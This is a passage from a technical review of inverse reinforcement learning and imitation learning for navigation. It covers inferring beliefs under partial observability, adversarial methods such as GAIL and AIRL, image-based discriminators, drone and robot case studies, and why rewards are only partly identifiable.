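A demonstrator with a limited view goes out of its way to look at things, and a learner can misread these detours. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent in a room with a light on one side. The agent has to finish at a target but can measure its position accurately only near the light, because the standard deviation of the measurement noise is 0.2 times the horizontal distance from the light. The agent therefore heads for the light first, away from the target, and turns back once it has measured its position accurately.

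The team fitted a cost function with a parameter $c$, whose true value was zero, for any inherent preference for being near the light. A maximum causal entropy method, which assumes that the agent knows its position, recovered the target but attributed the detour to a preference for the lit side of the room. Straub's method estimated $c$ to be close to zero and recovered roughly the right amount of sensory noise.

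The method works by tracking what the agent might believe. Apart from random noise, the agent's position and belief together determine what it does next, but its belief depends on earlier measurements that the observer never saw. The method therefore maintains a probability distribution over the agent's belief, updates it after each observed movement, and scores the next movement by averaging over the possible beliefs. Gaussian approximations make this fast enough to do in a single pass through the recording.

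In a simulated navigation task, the agent had noisy measurements of the distance and direction to a target. The method's parameter estimates had a median relative error of 0.31, compared with 1.99 for the baseline, whose typical estimate was off by about twice the true value. The agents in these tests followed the same kind of control model that the method assumes, so estimating a real person's parameters would be harder.

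The separation also depends on assumptions about the senses. Straub and colleagues specified in advance how noise grows with distance from the light, and estimated only its size. A learner that could choose any noise pattern and any cost function might well find several combinations that fit. Straub and colleagues expect such ambiguities as the number of parameters grows, and poor results when a belief has several peaks. The blind corner is one such case, because the walker thinks the alley is either open or blocked, and a Gaussian centred on "half blocked" describes neither possibility.

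### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) had already proposed a general approach of this sort. It assumes that an animal acts optimally given what it believes, though its beliefs about how the world works may be wrong. The method infers both the reward and the animal's world model, whereas ordinary IRL infers only the reward and some forms of inverse optimal control infer only the world model.

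Beliefs make the mathematics harder because they are sets of probabilities that can vary continuously, which leaves infinitely many policies to compare. With a finite number of states and actions, Ng and Russell could compare a policy with its alternatives using a finite list of inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) recounts how Choi and Kim dealt with this problem in 2011 by testing the agent's choices only at the beliefs that appear in its recorded trajectories. But their method requires a record of the agent's beliefs, and nobody has one for a real walker.

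Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement. They first train one neural network to act well under any combination of parameters $\theta$, which cover the agent's rewards, its sensory noise and its assumptions about how it moves. Then they look for the combination that best explains a recording. Since the observer can't see what the agent saw, the method samples 50 possible sequences of observations, works out the belief that each would have produced, and adjusts $\theta$ to increase

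$$\sum_{l}\sum_{t} \left[\ln O(o_t^{(l)} \mid s_t; \theta) + \ln \pi(a_t \mid b_t^{(l)}; \theta)\right]$$

The first term measures how likely the sampled observation $o$ was in the true state $s$, and the second measures how well the recorded action $a$ fits the resulting belief $b$. The method then draws new samples with the updated parameters and repeats.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on "catching fireflies", a task that neuroscientists give monkeys in virtual reality. With 500 recorded trajectories of about 5 to 15 time steps each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. However, the demonstrator was a simulated agent, and they describe applying the method to real animals as the next step.

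### Steering to a vanished target

Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, describe the monkeys' version of the task. A target appears on the ground 1 to 4 m away and vanishes after 300 milliseconds. The monkey steers towards it with a joystick and gets a reward if it stops within 65 cm. The textured ground shows how fast the monkey is moving, but each piece of texture lasts only about a quarter of a second, so there are no landmarks and the monkey has to add up its own movements to know where it is.

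Monkeys tend to stop short of the target. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki attribute this to discounting, since any stop inside the reward zone earns the same reward and stopping at the near side saves time. The artificial agents they trained with discounted rewards also stopped short, which supports the explanation. But a false belief could produce the same behaviour. If the target is 3 m away, a monkey that overestimates its speed by 10% will think it has arrived after covering 2.73 m, and will stop 27 cm early.

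The two explanations predict different relationships between shortfall and distance. The speed error would produce a shortfall of 18 cm for a target 2 m away and 27 cm for one 3 m away. An animal that is saving time has no reason to stop further short of distant targets. It may even aim closer to the centre of the zone, because it is less sure of its position after a long trip. The published slopes can't distinguish these patterns, because the team fitted lines through the origin, and the slope of such a line falls below 1 for any consistent shortfall. A smaller reward zone would be a more direct test, since it would leave less time to save but would not correct a false belief about speed.

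Two other manipulations target beliefs. Experimenters changed how far a given joystick movement carries the monkey, and they pushed the monkey off course at random moments. If a joystick movement carries the monkey twice as far as before, a monkey that relied only on its joystick would think it had gone 1.5 m when it had gone 3 m. Monkeys coped with both changes immediately, so they must also use what they see. The push is better for IRL because changing the joystick also changes how long each trip takes, and therefore how much a discounting animal gains by stopping early.

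Recordings from the monkeys' brains also provide evidence. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* reports that activity in that region predicted three monkeys' errors on individual trials. Disrupting the animals' model of the world strongly changed how neurons represented hidden quantities, but barely affected how they represented sensations and movements. For people, eye movements may be a more practical clue. Rothkopf and Hayhoe describe a laboratory task in which people watched two places for brief events and shifted their gaze according to their changing beliefs about where the next event would occur. At the blind corner, a glance down the alley would show that the walker had at least checked whether it was open.

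More recent work extends the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to richer settings, usually by simplifying one of the two. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers people's beliefs about where objects are, starting from every possible location and revising the probabilities as they act. For rewards, it infers which goal the person is pursuing, which is easier than estimating how they trade off several goals. *MA-UITD* (2026) recovers a separate reward for each of several interacting agents from fixed recordings. It first estimates predictive beliefs from the observed behaviour and then infers rewards given those estimates, leaving joint inference of the agents' internal beliefs to future work. If an estimated belief is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too, just as an observer with the full map mistakenly inferred a dislike of the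 alley.

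## Scores that compare the learner with the demonstration

A robot should be able to plan with a reward recovered by IRL even on a street without demonstrations. Many methods instead train the robot with a score for how closely its behaviour resembles the demonstrations. This score serves as the reward during training, but it may contain little information about what the demonstrator prefers.

### Training against a classifier

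If the aim is only to act like the demonstrator, a learner may not need to infer a cost function at all, as Ho and Ermon (2016) argue in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs the probability $D$ that they came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use the probability that they came from the learner, but most later papers use this version.) Training repeats three steps:

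1. The learner acts with its current policy and records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these records from the demonstrations.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on a reward that rises with $D$, such as $\log D - \log(1-D)$.

Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ be how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho_L(s,a)$ how often the learner does. The best possible discriminator outputs

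$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_L(s,a)}$$

which makes the reward $\log(\rho_E/\rho_L)$. Take the demonstrator who reaches a gate by the paved route nine times in ten and crosses the grass otherwise. The rewards for the two routes depend on what the learner is currently doing:

| Learner takes the paved route | Reward for paved | Reward for grass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.59 | −1.61 |
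| 90% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 99% of the time | −0.10 | 2.30 |

The score measures how the learner's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's, so a learner that avoids the grass more consistently than the demonstrator gets a reward for crossing it. When the two behaviours match exactly, $D$ is one half everywhere and every action has the same reward. A robot that used this final reward on a new street would have no reason to prefer any route.

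This is not a problem if only the policy is needed. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL's policies nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore class GAIL as imitation rather than IRL.

An output near one half can also mean that the discriminator has learned very little. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. They then varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output fell steadily from 0.52 to 0.50 as the distance grew, so it had learned that the demonstrator stays near the ball, but only weakly. The learner drifted to the centre and played passively.

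Sohm and colleagues don't claim that the weak signal caused this. The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 m/s, while the learner's were almost always at its limit of 1.0 m/s, so the discriminator may have relied on speed instead. But a discriminator using speed should have been right nearly every time, and this one was right only 55 to 60% of the time.

The discriminator's inputs also limit what it can compare. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies, gives its discriminator the robot's joint positions from a single moment, so the discriminator compares which positions occur but not their order. Given only a position at a single moment, a discriminator for navigation couldn't distinguish a robot that patrols a corridor clockwise from one that patrols it anticlockwise.

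### Keeping a reward inside the discriminator

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives a perfect match:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's probability of taking the action, which is already known, so only $f$ has to be learned. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, $D$ is again one half, but this now requires $f$ to equal the log of the demonstrator's probability. At the gate, $f$ is $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.1$ for the paved route and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$ for the grass, and the difference of 2.2 measures the demonstrator's preference for the paved route.

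This $f$ is the action's advantage, and it depends on the layout. If a fence later blocks the paved route, $f$ still favours turning towards it. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the reward for being in a state. The other two terms are potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They account for the part of the advantage that comes from where an action leads. In the ideal case, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value of each state plus a constant.

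That result holds only if the demonstrator follows the softmax policy of maximum causal entropy IRL, training reaches its ideal end point, and every action has a deterministic outcome. The true reward must also depend only on the state, which rules out a penalty for sharp turns unless turning is part of the state.

The last condition, *decomposability*, requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The pavement of square slabs fails this test. If the slabs are coloured like a chessboard, every step ahead, back, left or right changes colour, so no slab leads to both a black slab and a white one.

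With a discount factor of 0.8, we could add 0.8 to the reward of every white slab and subtract 1 from every black one. The discounted sum of these changes is 0 over any endless walk that starts on white and −1 over any that starts on black. The change therefore can't affect which route from a given slab is best, so the learner could recover a reward with a chessboard pattern that the demonstrator doesn't care about. Letting the walker stand still fixes this, because the colours then no longer have to alternate.

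Fu and colleagues tested whether the rewards carry over to new conditions. In small random problems with 16 states, the version with a state-only $g$ recovered the true reward. In a maze where a wall moved between training and testing, only that version consistently produced policies that reached the goal. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled two of its legs. A policy retrained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy.

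The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's policy was not retrained with the disabled legs. Adversarial IRL without the state-only restriction was retrained, and it also failed to move forward. On a running task where conditions did not change, however, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

In *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baghi and Dudek (2021) used this formulation to learn a state-only reward from the tracks of over 1,100 pedestrians. The inputs were hand-made features, such as the collision risk from people nearby. Because the tracks don't record actions, they replaced $\pi(a \mid s)$ with a constant for the pedestrians. They found this good enough for training, but the argument that $g$ matches the true reward relies on the real probabilities.

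### What a discriminator finds in an image

Camera images make it easy to tell the two sets of data apart by features unrelated to behavior. Suppose someone records demonstrations at noon and the robot trains in the evening. Brightness alone identifies the demonstrator's images, so $D$ is close to zero for everything the robot does, whether it keeps to the path or leaves it. A difference in camera height or background could have the same effect. In *SeMAIL* (2023), the demonstrator and the learner had different video backgrounds, and a standard image-based method gave the learner almost no positive signal.

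The problem gets worse as the learner improves, according to *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019). Early on, the discriminator can identify the learner by its clumsy behaviour. Once the learner behaves well, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator relies on those.

An experiment showed this with a simulated arm that had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It gave those demonstrations scores close to 1, but misclassified 25 new demonstrations of the same task as the learner's behaviour.

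Their remedy uses images that contain no useful behaviour, such as the first ten frames of each episode. Whenever the discriminator can distinguish the demonstrator's early frames from the learner's, training reduces its ability to do so. With the extra blocks present, this raised the arm's score from about 30 to about 180 out of 200. The method also needed random changes to the images during training, without which the score was only about 10. For a robot on a pavement, the same remedy could remove the influence of lighting and camera height. It might also make the discriminator less sensitive to the ground at the start of each route, which could be what the demonstrator cares about.

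*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino et al., 2025) instead removes most of an image's appearance before the discriminator receives it. The method compares the logarithm of each pixel's brightness in two consecutive frames and records only whether the pixel became much brighter, much darker or neither. Because it uses logarithms, doubling the light in both frames doesn't change the result. The paper reports good results on simulated locomotion and hand manipulation, where movement matters most. In navigation, the method would probably keep the edge between a lawn and a path but lose the colour that shows which side is grass.

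Early attempts to scale adversarial IRL to images went badly. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, ran it with convolutional networks and eight demonstrations from a trained program. On the racing game Enduro it scored zero, the same as random play. They then trained the discriminator on more of the learner's past behaviour, kept the scale of the reward steady, and tried compressing the images first. The improved versions learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. They scored some points, while the demonstrator scored over 400. In Catcher, a much simpler game, the best versions came close to the demonstrator's score.

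Memorisation was part of the problem, since the discriminator often rejected new games by the same demonstrator. But it can't be the whole explanation, because on Enduro compressing the images reduced memorisation more than adding data did, while adding data improved the score more. Methods without a discriminator have since done much better from pixels, including the Bayesian method that Bajgar and colleagues used to train an agent to play Pong.

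### Fast flight through trees

More recently, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested learning from images on a drone that flies between trees at 7 m/s. They trained it with *RAPID*, which uses inverse soft Q-learning and has no discriminator. A network learns Q-values, and RAPID calculates the reward from them by subtraction, as in Bajgar and colleagues' method.

Training raises this reward on the demonstrator's data, lowers it on the learner's and penalises large values on both. For a given learner, and leaving aside how flights end, the reward that best meets these aims is proportional to

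$$\frac{\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_L(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_L(s,a)}$$

Like GAIL's score, this score is zero everywhere when the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly. Training also includes a bonus for randomness, which prevents a perfect match, so some reward remains. But the score depends on both the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues describe the reward as coming from the difference between the learner's data and the demonstrator's.

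The demonstrator was a planning program with the full map, which the drone doesn't have. It produced 1,800 complete flights over 600 simulated maps, and the team cut these into about 100,000 short trajectories. The drone receives a 64-by-64-pixel depth image, its own velocity and orientation, and the direction to the goal. It outputs ten waypoints, 0.1 seconds apart. A depth image contains no colour or brightness, so the drone can't rely on some of the shortcuts available in ordinary images. The team also added realistic stereo noise to the simulated depth images.

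In simulation, each method flew 30 times at each tree density towards a goal 60 m away. The table gives average progress towards the goal. The paper labels these figures as metres, but several exceed 60, so they are presumably percentages. AGILE is a planner trained with DAgger, and LS-IQ is the earlier inverse Q-learning method that RAPID builds on.

| Ground area per tree | Behaviour cloning | LS-IQ | AGILE | RAPID |
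|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m² | 48 | 58 | 81 | 91 |
| 50 m² | 43 | 46 | 52 | 85 |
| 30 m² | 37 | 33 | 35 | 79 |
| 25 m² | 24 | 32 | 30 | 58 |

The comparison with LS-IQ is the most informative, because the two methods had the same network and settings and differed only in how they handled the end of a flight. LS-IQ assigns a reward of +2 for every step after a demonstrator's flight ends and −2 for every step after a learner's. With these values, the drone flew dangerously close to obstacles. Kim and colleagues changed the +2 to 0 and calculated the resulting totals exactly instead of estimating them. At one tree per 30 m², progress rose from 33 to 79. The gain therefore came from the treatment of endings, including a number that engineers chose, rather than from a better inference about what the demonstrator valued. As the paper describes it, that number also depends on whose flight ended,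 regardless of whether the drone reached the goal or crashed.

Without further training, a real drone flew through two forest sites and around large obstacles in two urban ones, reaching 8.8 m/s among trees less than 2 m apart. Kim and colleagues report no success rate for these flights. The drone sometimes slowed down before an obstacle, although the demonstrations kept a constant speed. They take this as a sign that it had captured the intention to avoid collisions. It could equally have learned to slow down because crashes in training incurred the hand-set penalty. Training a new policy on the learned reward alone, perhaps for a drone with different dynamics, would help distinguish between these explanations, but they tested only the original policy.

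The drone also has no memory of earlier images, and a wrong first turn at a large wall can end in a collision.

### Matching a walker's video

A similarity score can be designed by hand instead of learned. Karnan, Warnell and colleagues (2021) did this for *VOILA*, in which a wheeled robot learns to patrol a corridor from one video that a person recorded on a phone while walking. The phone was much higher than the robot's camera, and the video contains no record of actions.

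VOILA relies on *keypoints*, small distinctive patches such as the corner of a door frame, which existing software can recognise from different viewpoints. The match density $d(O, O')$ is the share of keypoints in image $O'$ that also appear in image $O$. At each step, the method finds the video frame that best matches the robot's current view $O_t$. Call the frame after it $\hat{O}$, and let $O^*$ be the best match for the robot's next view. The reward is

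$$d(O_{t+1}, O^*) + \left[\gamma\, d(O_{t+1}, \hat{O}) - d(O_t, \hat{O})\right] - 0.01\,\lvert \text{steering} \rvert$$

The first term rewards staying on the recorded route, and the bracket rewards moving along it. A crash or a view with fewer than ten matches scores −10.

Suppose the robot's current view contains 30% of the keypoints in $\hat{O}$. A step forward raises this to 50%, and $\hat{O}$ is now the best match. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no steering, the reward is $0.5 + (0.495 - 0.3) \approx 0.70$. If the robot turns towards a wall and both densities fall to 20%, the reward is about 0.10.

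Karnan and colleagues compared VOILA with GAIfO, a version of GAIL that needs no recorded actions. GAIfO could imitate the demonstrator only when the two cameras had the same viewpoint, while VOILA could do so even when the viewpoints differed. In a driving simulator, a VOILA policy trained on two stretches of road also followed roads it had never seen.

The policy transferred to those roads, but the reward could not have, because it is undefined on a road without a video to match. The reward also does not distinguish what the walker wanted from what merely happened. If the walker had stepped around a bicycle that was gone the next day, the robot would still earn more for following the detour than for going straight.

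### Progress towards the goal

Progress models estimate from video how much of a task is complete, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Recent ones are mostly for robot arms. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from IRL. A progress model scores how far the task has advanced and doesn't require the robot to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

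Suppose a gate is 20 m away across a flower bed, and the demonstrator walks 30 m around the bed to reach it. An IRL learner can infer that treading on the flowers is worse than walking an extra 10 m. A model that measures progress by the remaining distance to the gate instead gives the robot a steadily rising score for driving straight through the bed. It may also lower the score at the start of the detour, when the demonstrator turns away from the gate.

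A progress model can handle a demonstrator's recovered mistakes better than IRL does. If the demonstrator enters a dead end and comes back, an IRL learner may assign reward to something in the dead end, whereas a progress model should show progress falling and then recovering. But many progress models take their training labels from elapsed time, so the labels keep rising in the dead end. Some models learn about setbacks from demonstrations played backwards, which can show physically impossible events.

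Wang and colleagues therefore released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, in which annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong. Progress normally rises at a constant rate within a stage. During an error it falls, no faster than it had been rising, and then rises quickly enough to finish the stage on time.

For example, suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, with an error from frame 60 to frame 80. Progress rises to 0.40, falls to 0.35, and then climbs to 0.50 at three times the original rate. The model, REMORA, also keeps a memory of earlier images, since two stages can look alike. A robot that goes down a corridor and back has the same problem. When it is near the start or the end of the task, averaging the two possibilities would put it halfway through. REMORA tracked progress more accurately than SARM,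 an earlier model.

Engineers can use changes in estimated progress as a reward for reinforcement learning. These changes add up to 1 over any completed task. The robot regains the 0.05 lost during the error when it recovers, so the mistake delays it but doesn't reduce its total reward. The size of the fall also depends on how long an error lasts, not on how serious it is. Under the same labelling rule, two seconds of pushing past a pedestrian would lower a delivery robot's score no more than two seconds of facing the wrong way.

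## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour, and which ones transfer

Infinitely many rewards explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data also gives the right result in the intended application. A reward with the right optimal policy in the demonstrator's environment is enough for a robot that repeats the same task there, but not for one that has to work somewhere new. A better algorithm can't remove the ambiguity, because the demonstrations don't contain the information needed to resolve it.

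### Changes that behaviour doesn't reveal

The all-zero reward fits any behaviour if the learner assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally. Under the softmax choice model, it fits only random behaviour, because it predicts that the demonstrator steps at random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the familiar all-zero example gives the false impression that no reward can be identified.

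The learner also cannot tell whether every reward has been multiplied by the same positive number unless it knows the randomness parameter $\beta$. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not change behaviour on a walk that never ends, but if the walk ends at a gate, a bonus of 2 per step makes longer walks more attractive.

Potential shaping is harder to detect. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

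$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potentials can be any numbers, except that the state where a walk ends must have a potential of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof adds up the extra terms along a walk that starts in $s_0$:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

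The positive term from each step cancels the negative term from the next, and on an endless walk discounting shrinks the last term to zero, so only the first potential remains. Every walk from $s_0$ therefore changes in value by the same amount. In any state $s$, all the Q-values fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose a corridor has cells A, B and C followed by a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.8. The potentials are 6.4 for A, 8 for B, 10 for C and 0 for the goal.

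| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 |
| C to goal | 10 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | −2.88 |
| C back to B | 0 | −3.60 |

Walking straight from A to the goal has a return of 6.4 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one. Going back once from B to A on the way has returns of 4.10 and −2.30. Shaping lowers both returns by 6.4, the potential of A. The two rewards produce identical behaviour, but someone reading the shaped one might conclude that the walker doesn't care about the goal and only dislikes turning back.

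Uncertain outcomes allow another change to the reward, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose a walker who steps onto an icy slab slips into a flower bed one time in ten. A penalty of 10 for landing in the flower bed has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 for every step onto the slab, so both explain the same detours. Once the ice melts and the walker no longer slips, only the second still penalises stepping on the slab.

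Demonstrations also give no information about the rewards of places that the demonstrator couldn't reach. A courtyard behind a locked gate could have any reward, whereas a pond that walkers could cut through but always go round is probably unattractive. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add the case of a starting point that the agent leaves at once and never revisits. Every walk collects the starting point's reward once, so the size of that reward doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

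### When a wall moves

Two rewards that agree in one layout can disagree in another. Suppose a walker at a junction can reach a gate in three steps through a short passage or in six through a long one, and takes the short one. A learning algorithm assigns each cell a penalty equal to its distance from the gate in steps. This reward reproduces the walker's behaviour because the shortest route also has the lowest total penalty.

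Then someone bricks up the short passage just before the gate. The cell beside the new wall keeps its reward of −1, because it used to be one step from the gate. With a discount factor of 0.8, entering the dead end and standing there forever gives a return of −6, while taking the long passage gives −10.6, so an agent with this reward walks to the wall and stays there. If the walker's real reward was 10 for reaching the gate and 0 elsewhere, an agent with that reward would take the long passage, for a return of 3.3.

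The same distances would do no harm if the learner had added them to the real reward as shaping potentials, because the extra terms would still cancel along every walk in the new layout, including the one that ends at the wall. But they cancel only for the original discount factor. A reward shaped for a discount factor of 0.8 subtracts an extra $0.1\,\Phi(s')$ at every step for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. The reward must also depend on where each step lands. A learner that stores one number per cell and action calculates the shaping term from the old layout, so the number will be wrong for any step that the wall now blocks.

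### Shade or grass?

Images add a different kind of ambiguity, because some visual features always occur together. In the earlier example, the demonstrator chooses a 10-step paved route over an 8-step route with 4 cells of grass nine times in ten. With $\beta = 1$, each grass cell has an extra cost of 1.05. If trees shade all the grass and none of the paving, the choices determine only that the extra costs of grass and shade add up to 1.05 per cell.

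How a learner divides this cost depends on the details of training. If the reward is a weighted sum and both weights start at zero, gradient ascent increases each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If shade has a value of 2 in the network's input and grass a value of 1, shade ends up with a cost of 0.84 and grass with 0.21, regardless of which one the demonstrator was avoiding.

On a new street, the short route crosses 4 cells of shaded paving, and the sunny detour again takes 10 steps. The robot estimates the cost of the short route at 11.4 and takes the detour unnecessarily. When the short route crosses a sunny lawn instead, the robot estimates its cost at 8.8 and drives over the grass. A demonstration on a sunny lawn or a counterfactual path across it would help, but more demonstrations beside the same trees wouldn't.

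### What a learner can identify

Cao and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown when the learner has the demonstrator's entire policy and knows the transition function, the discount factor and $\beta$. They assume a demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy. With $\beta = 1$, the rewards that fit are

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

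where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward, and $v$ is then the soft value of each state under that reward. On a pavement of 100 slabs with five actions (four steps and standing still), there are 500 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each slab.

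A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can supply the missing information. Suppose a walker chooses between a near target one step away and a far one two steps away, and the walk ends at either. The log-odds of choosing the near target are $r_{\text{near}} - \gamma\, r_{\text{far}}$. If the walker has a discount factor of 0.8 and log-odds of −4, the rewards could be 4 and 10, 0 and 5, or many other pairs. If a second, less patient walker with the same rewards has a discount factor of 0.3 and log-odds of 1, only 4 and 10 fit both walkers.

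The two discount factors need to be far apart. In this example, an error of 0.2 in the difference between the log-odds changes the estimate for the far target by 0.4, but the same error would change the estimate by 4 if the second discount factor were 0.75. Cao and colleagues give a general version of this warning, because a learner always has to estimate the policies from limited data.

Different layouts can also help, if they differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that observing two environments can't reveal a change in the reward if shaping can produce that change in both, even with different potentials. On the 100 slabs, a new wall between two neighbours rules out only the potentials that differ between those two slabs, so 99 numbers are still free. Observing a demonstrator with a second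 known discount factor leaves only one free number, a constant added to every reward.

These results, like those in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), require demonstrators who share a reward. But two people on the same pavement may well want different things, and nobody observes their discount factors directly.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. If a walk lasts exactly $T$ steps and can finish anywhere, shaping leaves a remainder of $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, which makes some finishing places better than others and so changes the demonstrator's choices. Kim and colleagues study worlds where each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere. They prove that, with a long enough deadline, the learner can identify every reward up to a constant if and only if no number above 1 divides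 the length of every loop. As with the condition for adversarial IRL, the square slabs meet this condition only if the walker can stand still, because every other loop has an even number of steps. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who study mice in mazes to let the mouse stay put. But most navigation demonstrations end at a goal rather than a deadline, so the remainder is zero for every route and shaping is undetectable again.

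Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as adversarial IRL does. Cao and colleagues show that adversarial IRL's condition on linked states isn't sufficient by itself. If an agent has only one action and that action can lead anywhere, all the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. The condition is necessary and sufficient if outcomes are certain, or if each state offers as many independent actions as there are possible next states. The assumption can also be tested. On the 100 slabs, a state-only reward has to satisfy 400 equations with 100 unknown values, and for most policies no such reward would satisfy them all.

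Although a reward map gives each cell a single reward, these results may not carry over to robots, because they assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. A typical TravSUITE demonstration crosses about 1% of its map, so the network has to infer the remaining rewards from how the ground looks. For robots with cameras, confusing shade with grass is probably a bigger risk than ambiguity from potential shaping.

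### Preferences or mistakes?

All these results assume that the choice model is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, and prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

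A walker who steps around every puddle may dislike wet feet and plan well. But someone who loves wet feet and always picks the worst action would take the same steps, and so would someone who wants nothing and avoids puddles by reflex. These three explanations predict the same behaviour on every street, so observing more environments doesn't help distinguish them, although it can help with the ambiguity caused by reward shaping. The difference matters for a robot that plans on the walker's behalf, because a robot that assumed the second explanation would steer the walker through the puddles.

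Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because the strange explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. For example, replacing a good planner with a perfectly bad one and reversing the sign of the reward produces the same behaviour, and this takes little more than two minus signs.

One objection is that the same argument would rule out finding laws of physics, since a list of everything that happened could always replace them, yet physicists still find laws. Human preferences and planning are complicated, but together they could still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour. This objection counts somewhat against the explanation by reflex, but much less against the two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of an explanation. The signs don't affect predictions of where the walker will step, but a robot that acts on the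 walker's reward needs to get them right.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about rationality that it can't get from observation. The softmax choice model with a positive $\beta$ already includes one, because it makes better actions more likely, which rules out the person who loves wet feet. This assumption is broadly safe for walking, because people mostly go where they want to go. The argument matters more for details, such as whether someone who brushes against a bollard was careless or didn't mind.

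Researchers can also try to improve the choice model. Skalse and Abate (2024) review several attempts in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the choice model from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties. In 2021, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong choice model can cause large errors in the reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. This suggests that a roughly correct model can be useful, despite the impossibility result. Skalse and Abate also calculate how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They doubt that any choice model will be completely right, since people often discount the future and weigh risks in ways that the standard models leave out.

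### Learned rewards in unseen houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of whether rewards transfer better than policies. A simulated robot received commands such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed" in 76 house layouts. A network computed a reward from the command and four semantic images of the surroundings. These images label each pixel with a type of object, so the network didn't have to recognise objects from colour.

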